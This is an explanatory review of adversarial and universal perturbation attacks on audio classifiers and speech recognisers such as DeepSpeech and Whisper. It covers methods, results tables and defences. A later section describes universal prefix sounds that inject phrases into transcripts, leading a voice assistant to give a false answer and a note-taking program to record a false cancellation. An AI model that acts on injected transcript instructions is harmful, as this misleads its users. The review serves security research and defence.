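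The saliency-map attack's perturbations look quite different from those of gradient-sign attacks. When Li and colleagues trained a network to detect recordings altered by the repeated gradient sign method, it recognised new examples with 99.8% accuracy but did no better than chance on the saliency-map attack. A detector trained on the saliency-map attack transferred better, with an equal error rate of 10.15% on gradient-sign examples after the threshold was adjusted. A detector trained on both attacks recognised both with about 99% accuracy.

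### Can anyone play the altered spectrogram?

In these experiments on environmental sounds, emotion recognition and speaker verification, the attacks changed the network's input features directly, rather than the audio. An attacker would usually have to give a deployed system a sound. A changed spectrogram may not correspond to any sound, because neighbouring windows overlap and share samples.

A waveform of three samples is enough to show the problem. Let the waveform be $(0, 0, 2)$ and use windows of two samples, so that the middle sample belongs to both. The Fourier transform of two samples consists of their sum and their difference, and the spectrogram contains the squares:

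| | Squared sum | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| First window, $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |
| Second window, $(0, 2)$ | 4 | 4 |

Now suppose that the saliency-map attack lowers the last entry from 4 to 1. The first window still requires the first two samples to be 0, so both entries for the second window must equal the square of the third sample. That square cannot be both 4 and 1, so no waveform has this spectrogram.

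A spectrogram computed with a window of 2,048 samples and a step of 512, both common defaults, gains 1,025 entries for every 512 new samples. It therefore has about twice as many numbers as the recording, so an attacker who changes the entries freely will almost always get an array that no sound could produce.

Converting a waveform to a spectrogram also loses information. For example, the waveforms $(0, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 0, -2)$ have the same spectrogram. Esmaeilpour and colleagues called the conversion lossy in 2020, but their 2022 version described the waveform and the spectrogram as "bijectively convertible" and saw no technical difficulty in rebuilding a sound from an altered spectrogram. The 2020 description is correct for the squared magnitudes they use. Their attacks changed arrays that had been resized to 128 by 128 entries, so an attacker would also have to undo the resizing.

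An attacker can still compute a waveform whose spectrogram is as close as possible to the altered one, but part of the perturbation will have changed when the system converts this waveform back into a spectrogram. DeepFool's perturbations are more likely than most to fail as a result, because they move the input only just past the decision boundary, and a small change can move it back.

Cepstral features further complicate the saliency-map attack, because changing one coefficient adds a wave-shaped pattern to the energies of all the frequency bands in that frame. This can alter the sound across its whole frequency range, so a small l0 norm in the features doesn't guarantee that people will hear only a small or local change.

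Attacking the waveform directly avoids these problems, since every change to the samples gives another valid recording. Facchinetti and colleagues describe an early example by Gong and Poellabauer, who applied the fast gradient sign method to raw speech. The attack raised the error rates of two binary emotion classifiers, one from 16% to 48% and the other from 15% to 42.5%. Its perturbations were smaller and more effective than an attack on MFCCs could achieve.

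Even when an attack produces a valid waveform, a small change to that waveform may undo the attack. Esmaeilpour and colleagues also trained networks on raw environmental sounds, and attacks reduced the networks' performance by 30% on average. Multiplying an attacked waveform by a small random number, which to a listener only changes the volume, restored the correct label. Playing a sound through a loudspeaker also changes its volume, and adds echoes and background noise. Some attacks still work after playback, including one on an x-vector system that Wu and colleagues cite as the first of its kind, but an attacker has to design the perturbation to withstand these changes.

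## How did the universal image attack become an audio attack?

In January 2018, Carlini and Wagner described their speech attack in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. The attack could not survive being played through a loudspeaker. Among the questions the paper left open were whether any attack could, and whether universal perturbations exist for audio. In 2019, three groups showed that they do by adapting the universal image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues. Universal perturbations that also survive playback took longer to develop.

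### The same loop with a different inner step

Neekhara and colleagues adapted the image algorithm to attack the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They kept its loop and norm limit, but changed what counts as success and how the algorithm finds each update to the perturbation.

| Step | Image algorithm (2016) | Speech algorithm (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $v = 0$ | $v = 0$ |
| Skip an input if | $v$ already changes its label | $v$ already changes its transcript enough |
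| Otherwise look for | the smallest l2 push that changes the label | the smallest l2 push that changes the transcript enough |
| Method for the push | DeepFool | signed-gradient steps on the CTC loss |
| Update | add the push to $v$ and project $v$ under the cap | add the push to $v$ and clip each sample to the cap |
| Stop when | $v$ fools the network on enough of the sample images | $v$ succeeds on enough validation recordings |

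"Enough" means a character error rate (CER) above 0.5. The CER is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the first transcript into the second, divided by the length of the first. It can exceed 1, as when "no" becomes "nothing", which takes five insertions and gives a CER of 5/2, or 2.5. Both transcripts come from the recogniser, so the CER, like the fooling ratio, measures a change in output, not necessarily a new mistake.

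DeepFool can't supply the push, because a transcript has no single decision boundary to cross. The speech algorithm instead minimises

$$J(r) = c\,\|r\|_2^2 - L_{\text{CTC}}(x + v + r,\; C(x)),$$

where $C(x)$ is the recogniser's transcript of the original recording. The first term keeps the push short, and the second makes the original transcript less likely. Each step moves every sample by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers $J$, then clips the result so that $v + r$ stays under the cap. The steps continue until the CER passes 0.5.

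The speech algorithm's search was coarser than DeepFool's because it moved each sample by a fixed 5 units at a time on the 16-bit scale. The caps in the experiments ranged from 100 to 400. Exact minimal pushes were never necessary, though, since the image algorithm doesn't find the smallest universal perturbation either.

Recordings also differ in length, whereas photographs are resized to the same dimensions for a classifier. Neekhara and colleagues made the perturbation 150,000 samples long, about nine seconds. They trimmed it for shorter recordings and padded it with zeros for longer ones, so the end of a long recording stays unaltered.

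### Results on DeepSpeech

They computed the perturbations from 5,000 recordings in Common Voice, a collection of English speech, and tested them on other recordings. They also tried the same perturbations on WaveNet, a recogniser with a different design.

| Cap on each sample | Relative loudness | DeepSpeech success | Mean CER | WaveNet success | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56.1% | 0.64 | – | – |
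| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 0.82 | 27.0% | 0.37 |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 0.95 | 31.2% | 0.40 |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 1.11 | 42.1% | 0.47 |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 1.07 | 63.3% | 0.60 |

At −32 dB, the perturbation ruined nearly nine transcripts in ten. Raising the cap from 300 to 400 did not improve the attack on DeepSpeech but made it much more effective on WaveNet, so transfer needs a louder perturbation than the white-box attack. The often-quoted transfer rate of 63% was measured at the loudest setting. At the level that worked best on DeepSpeech, the attack failed on most WaveNet transcripts.

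The paper reports a success rate of 80.47% with 1,000 recordings and a cap of 200. It reports the same rate for 5,000 recordings, so either the extra data made no difference or one of the two figures is an error.

Neekhara and colleagues also compared their perturbation with uniform random noise of the same peak amplitude, which succeeded far less often. (Their text reports a 65% success rate for the universal perturbation at a cap of 100, but their table gives 56%.) They take the noise's lower success rate as support for the idea that universal perturbations exploit correlations between decision boundaries. The comparison shows that direction matters, but it isn't quite fair, because the universal perturbation could carry up to three times as much energy at the same peak. Noise drawn uniformly between −100 and 100 has a typical amplitude of 58, while signed steps can push many of the perturbation's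 samples to the cap.

### Building the perturbation from all recordings at once

Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, attacked classifiers that take the raw waveform and choose from a fixed list of classes. The greedy version of their attack follows the image algorithm but replaces DeepFool with DDN, the minimum-norm attack that adjusts direction and length separately. DeepFool would have worked here, but they also wanted targeted perturbations.

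Their second method drops the loop over single recordings. It takes a batch of recordings and minimises, on average,

$$\text{SPL}(v) + c\,\max\left(Z_y - \max_{j \neq y} Z_j,\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and $Z_j$ is the logit of class $j$ for the altered recording. The second term is the familiar penalty from Carlini and Wagner's image attack, with $\kappa$ setting how far a wrong class must lead. The first term stands for sound pressure level, which Abdoli and colleagues present as more realistic than a norm. But they compute it as $20\log_{10}$ of the perturbation's root mean square, without any reference to pressure in the air. That is the l2 norm on a logarithmic scale, so it brings the method no closer to what people hear.

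The method adds the perturbation after a tanh change of variable to keep samples in range. The same perturbation therefore changes loud samples less than quiet ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is silence, adding 0.1 to the transformed value moves a sample at 0.5 by 0.050 but one at 0.95 by only 0.009.

The next table compares the untargeted versions on UrbanSound8K, the set of everyday sounds in ten classes. Both methods used 1,000 training clips, and the success rates are for 874 test clips. A higher signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) means a quieter perturbation.

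| Network | Greedy success | Greedy SNR | Penalty success | Penalty SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN, random first layer | 41.2% | 25.2 dB | 87.6% | 20.4 dB |
| 1D CNN, fixed sound filters | 73.7% | 22.9 dB | 85.8% | 20.6 dB |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% | 25.0 dB | 83.1% | 18.7 dB |
| SincNet | 88.6% | 24.0 dB | 91.9% | 30.0 dB |
| SincNet with VGG19 | 83.8% | 26.4 dB | 86.5% | 23.6 dB |

The penalty method had a higher success rate on every network. The greedy method had reached 90% on the training clips for each network, but its perturbations didn't carry over to new sounds. Abdoli and colleagues describe the two methods' noise levels as relatively similar, but on four of the five networks the penalty method's noise was louder by 2.4 to 6.2 dB, and 6 dB is a doubling of amplitude. SincNet was the only network where the penalty method had both more success and less noise.

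The penalty method's advantage over the greedy algorithm grew when data was scarce. The greedy algorithm skips any recording on which the perturbation already fools the network, while the penalty method uses every recording in every batch. With a single clip, the penalty method fooled one network on an average of 70% of the test sounds, ranging from 56% to 80% depending on the clip's class. The average was 60% for perturbations targeted at a chosen class. These single-clip perturbations were loud, with an average SNR of 18.5 dB for the untargeted ones.

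The two untargeted methods succeeded on 83% and 88% of the recordings against the network that had won a public competition in recognising spoken commands. The network's accuracy fell to 19%. The paper calls this close to random guessing, but a random choice among the network's 32 outputs would be right only about 3% of the time.

Untargeted perturbations from the penalty method fooled other networks on 10% to 70% of sounds. The targeted ones produced the chosen label on other networks for only 10% to 25% of sounds, and because there were ten classes, some of those sounds may already have had that label.

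Abdoli and colleagues also give a proof that the penalty method converges to a solution of the original problem, but their experiments are much better evidence for the method. The proof holds for convex problems with $\kappa = 0$, as they acknowledge in a footnote, whereas neural networks aren't convex and the experiments used values of $\kappa$ from 10 to 90. The proof also assumes that the final perturbation satisfies the constraint of fooling the network on every recording, which is most of what one would want to prove.

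### Keeping DeepFool for spoken commands

The third group, Vadillo and Santana (2019), changed the image algorithm least. In *Universal adversarial examples in speech command classification*, they attacked a network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes (ten command words, "unknown" and "silence"). Because there were so few classes and each recording had only one label, they could keep DeepFool as the inner step.

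They did have to change the update, because adding every push made the fooling ratio jump up and down. Their algorithm keeps a push only if it raises the ratio over the whole sample, a rule called hill climbing. In the example of two images with perpendicular normals, the image algorithm ended with a perturbation that fooled the classifier on neither image. Hill climbing would have kept the first push and rejected the second, so the perturbation would have fooled the classifier on one of the two. However, hill climbing requires testing the perturbation on every recording after each push.

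The resulting perturbation fooled the network on 46.6% of validation recordings, at an average relative loudness of −36.4 dB. Vadillo and Santana counted only recordings that the network had classified correctly without the perturbation, so each counted error is new. On a second network with the same design but different weights and slightly different features, the fooling rate was 38.7%.

They also computed perturbations meant for one class only. The table compares these with the fully universal one for four classes.

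| Class | Single-class perturbation | Loudness | On second network | Fully universal | Loudness | On second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 83.8% | −45.0 dB | 7.2% | 66.2% | −36.7 dB | 51.2% |
| "Go" | 80.1% | −42.6 dB | 32.4% | 63.3% | −38.0 dB | 51.7% |
| "Left" | 49.7% | −38.4 dB | 17.7% | 0% | −37.6 dB | 0.3% |
| Silence | 19.5% | −27.3 dB | 12.6% | 18.7% | −23.9 dB | 35.5% |

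The fully universal perturbation never fooled the network on "left". A likely reason is that it pushes other words towards "left", much as the image perturbations moved most photographs to a few dominant labels. The results for pairs of words fit this explanation. A perturbation computed for "yes" and "left" together fooled the network on 71% of the "yes" recordings and none of the "left" ones.

Vadillo and Santana suggest that perturbations covering more classes also transfer better to other networks. The results in the table seem consistent with this, but the fully universal perturbation is also louder. For "no" it is 8 dB louder, which is 2.6 times the amplitude, and on WaveNet increasing the loudness alone had improved transfer. It is hard to separate the effects of class coverage and loudness without a comparison at equal loudness.

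A perturbation for one class could still be useful to an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that users soon notice when a system fails on everything, so a perturbation that affects only chosen classes is harder to detect.

The study's other contribution is a different way to measure loudness. By the usual peak measure, the perturbations were quieter than −32 dB for every class except silence. Vadillo and Santana instead used average amplitude, and measured the spoken part of each recording separately from the background around it. Most perturbations were still below −32 dB in the spoken part, but a large share were not in the background, and the researchers invite readers to hear the noise for themselves. On their page of sound examples, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Command Classification*, one perturbation is at −32 dB by the usual measure but −8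 dB by theirs, or 40% of the average amplitude. Another is at −30 dB by the usual measure and −11 dB by theirs, so the two measures rank these perturbations in opposite orders.

### Unknown timing and real rooms

All three 2019 studies added the perturbation to a digital file, starting at the first sample. An attacker using a loudspeaker doesn't know when a person will start talking, and a small timing error can matter. Half a cycle of a 1,000 Hz tone lasts half a millisecond, in which sound travels 17 centimetres. Moving the loudspeaker that much closer or farther away reverses the tone's sign relative to the speech, and where the decision boundary is flat, a reversed perturbation pushes the input away from the boundary.

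The room alters the sound too. If a wall returns one echo at half strength, the microphone picks up the perturbation plus a delayed, half-strength copy. Loudspeakers and microphones also weaken very low and very high frequencies, and the attacker can't be sure how loud the perturbation will be when it reaches the microphone. Abdoli and colleagues report that their perturbations did not work well when played aloud.

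The usual remedy is to simulate many conditions and look for a perturbation that works on average across them. *AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) describes two examples from 2020. AdvPulse, by Li and colleagues, uses a sound shorter than a second and averages over the moments when it might begin. Xie and colleagues attacked speaker recognition with a short perturbation that they repeated or cut to fit the recording, and they simulated how rooms change it. *GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) reports that AdvPulse also worked when played aloud but was tested only on speaker recognition and a ten-word command classifier.

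AudioFool deals with timing by repeating a short waveform. To find that waveform, the algorithm searches over the strengths of a set of frequencies rather than over all waveforms. If the pattern repeats every 240 samples, a delay of 250 samples has the same effect as a delay of 10. A shorter pattern is less sensitive to timing but leaves fewer numbers to adjust. Fakih and colleagues designed their pattern for delays of up to 30 milliseconds, about the time sound takes to travel ten metres.

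The algorithm still uses DeepFool as its inner step, now to find the smallest perturbation within the set of frequencies. It averages the successful perturbations over a batch of recordings, which makes each update steadier than one based on a single recording.

The tests used one-second commands and two networks. AudioNet takes the raw waveform, and SpecCRNN takes cepstral coefficients and has a recurrent layer. The table gives fooling ratios for the frequency method and for the same algorithm applied directly to the waveform.

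| Computed on | AudioNet, waveform | AudioNet, frequency | SpecCRNN, waveform | SpecCRNN, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioNet | 73% | 95.7% | 60% | 51% |
| SpecCRNN | 78% | 95.4% | 74% | 53% |

Frequency attacks were more potent only on AudioNet, although Fakih and colleagues conclude that they are more potent overall. On SpecCRNN, frequency attacks did worse, even when computed on that network. The researchers' other claim, that frequency attacks lose less of their effect when shifted in time, is better supported, as it held on average over 100 perturbations of each kind.

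They also played commands and perturbations from separate loudspeakers, in a quiet suburb and a busy university common room, and recorded both with a tablet. The frequency method led by up to 12.7 percentage points in these recordings, compared with 20.2 in software. But the lead appeared only at signal-to-noise ratios between 4 and 15 dB. Even at 15 dB, a perturbation would normally have 18% of the speech's typical amplitude, which is closer to jamming than to a hidden change.

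### Current speech recognisers

Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. This helps an attacker, because an early error can affect everything that follows. Recognisers trained with the CTC loss, such as DeepSpeech, predict each frame separately, so a disturbance at the start tends to affect only the start of the transcript.

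Researchers therefore began putting the universal sound before the speech instead of overlaying it. According to Liu and colleagues, Raina and colleagues found a 0.64-second sound in 2024 that makes Whisper stop before transcribing anything, with a success rate above 97%. Raina and Gales then found one that makes Whisper translate when the user has asked for a transcript. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, note that many of the most effective attacks on recognisers still need a new perturbation for each recording.

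GhostPrefix extends the idea to 13 models, with a sound that usually lasts about a second. For each model, Liu and colleagues computed one sound that makes a chosen phrase appear before the real transcript. For the eight models that generate text piece by piece, they also computed one sound that replaces the whole transcript with a chosen sentence and another that ruins the transcript. They had full access to every model and tested the sounds on English audiobook recordings they had not used to compute them.

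| Models | Chosen phrase appears | Words changed in the rest | Whole transcript replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0, with CTC (3) | 94.2–99.9% | 1–4% | – |
| OmniASR, with CTC (2) | 99.6–99.8% | 2–4% | – |
| OmniASR, with a language-model decoder (2) | 99.9–100% | 2% | 91.5–91.8% |
| Whisper (6) | 92.1–99.7% | 10–21% | 83.9–99.6% |

The paper lists no CTC model for the other two goals, so its claim to cover all the main designs holds only for adding a phrase. This gap would be expected if a CTC recogniser keeps the damage local. The attack that ruins transcripts produced a word error rate (the CER's counterpart for words) of almost exactly 1 on all six Whisper models. An empty transcript would also have a word error rate of 1, so the attack may mostly have made Whisper output nothing, as Raina and colleagues' sound did.

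To make the sounds work when played through a loudspeaker, Liu and colleagues trained them with simulated echoes, filtering, background noise and random pauses. Across three models, the average success rate was 91.5% for adding a phrase and 89.5% for replacing the transcript. Success rates were highest in quiet surroundings and fell to between 73% and 83% in a moving car. These are strong results, but in the indoor tests the loudspeaker was only 10 or 20 centimetres from the victim's laptop, and each setting used only one or two speech recordings. A test with five people talking freely also succeeded, though only against one small version of Whisper.

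The attack can also affect software that relies on the transcript. After an injected instruction, a voice assistant named Albuquerque as the capital of the United States, and a note-taking program recorded that a meeting had been cancelled. During the assistant's test, Zoom transcribed the same conversation without the injected phrase, which suggests that the sound did not transfer to Zoom's recogniser. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the sound is stealthy, but the fact that software ignores a noise is weak evidence about whether people hear it.

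*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) applies universal adversarial sounds to models that join a speech encoder to a large language model. Its references include studies of whether audio can get past a model's safeguards.

### Still easy to hear

The first universal image perturbations were meant to be nearly invisible. Audio attacks have moved away from that aim, mostly because quiet perturbations are too weak. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which uses perturbations to protect speakers from unwanted transcription, reports that universal ones still have to be large and leave the audio noisy. *DUAP* (2026) finds that universal attacks on speech recognition need much larger perturbations than those on speaker recognition, so large that an l-infinity limit can't preserve the sound quality. It adds a model of psychoacoustic masking to hide the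 extra energy under the speech.

A sound played before the speech has no speech to mask it, so Liu and colleagues disguise theirs as a phone notification or a car horn. The norm therefore limits how far the attack can differ from that sound, rather than from anyone's speech. Listeners rated how natural the disguised sounds were on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages for the three models were between 2.4 and 2.9, compared with 4.1 for ordinary recordings of such sounds. Listeners could evidently tell that something was odd, but someone who isn't listening for it might take the sound for a poor recording.

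### Defences against a reused sound

Because the attacker uses the same sound everywhere, Liu and colleagues suggest that a service could compare the first second of many incoming recordings and flag any sound that recurs. Real notification tones also recur, so they could be flagged by mistake. The researchers also propose training recognisers on such attacks, and running a CTC decoder beside the main one and rejecting transcripts when the two outputs differ. In their tests, steady background noise barely weakened the attack, because the attack had been trained with it. Short clicks or claps over the sound lowered its success noticeably, though they give no figures for this.

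AudioFool's perturbations have a different weakness. Much of their energy lies near 500 and 1,000 Hz, so a filter could remove part of it. Those frequencies also carry much of the human voice, which limits how much a defender can remove. Fakih and colleagues suggest that an attacker could respond to filtering with a pattern that changes over time.

Defenders can also watch the model's output for a sudden excess of one command. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2020) shows that attacks on a command classifier, including DeepFool, change how often it predicts each word. The paper's own method avoids this change by choosing each recording's target at random, with probabilities that reproduce the usual frequencies. This requires a separate perturbation for each recording, so an attacker who has only one fixed sound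 can't use it.
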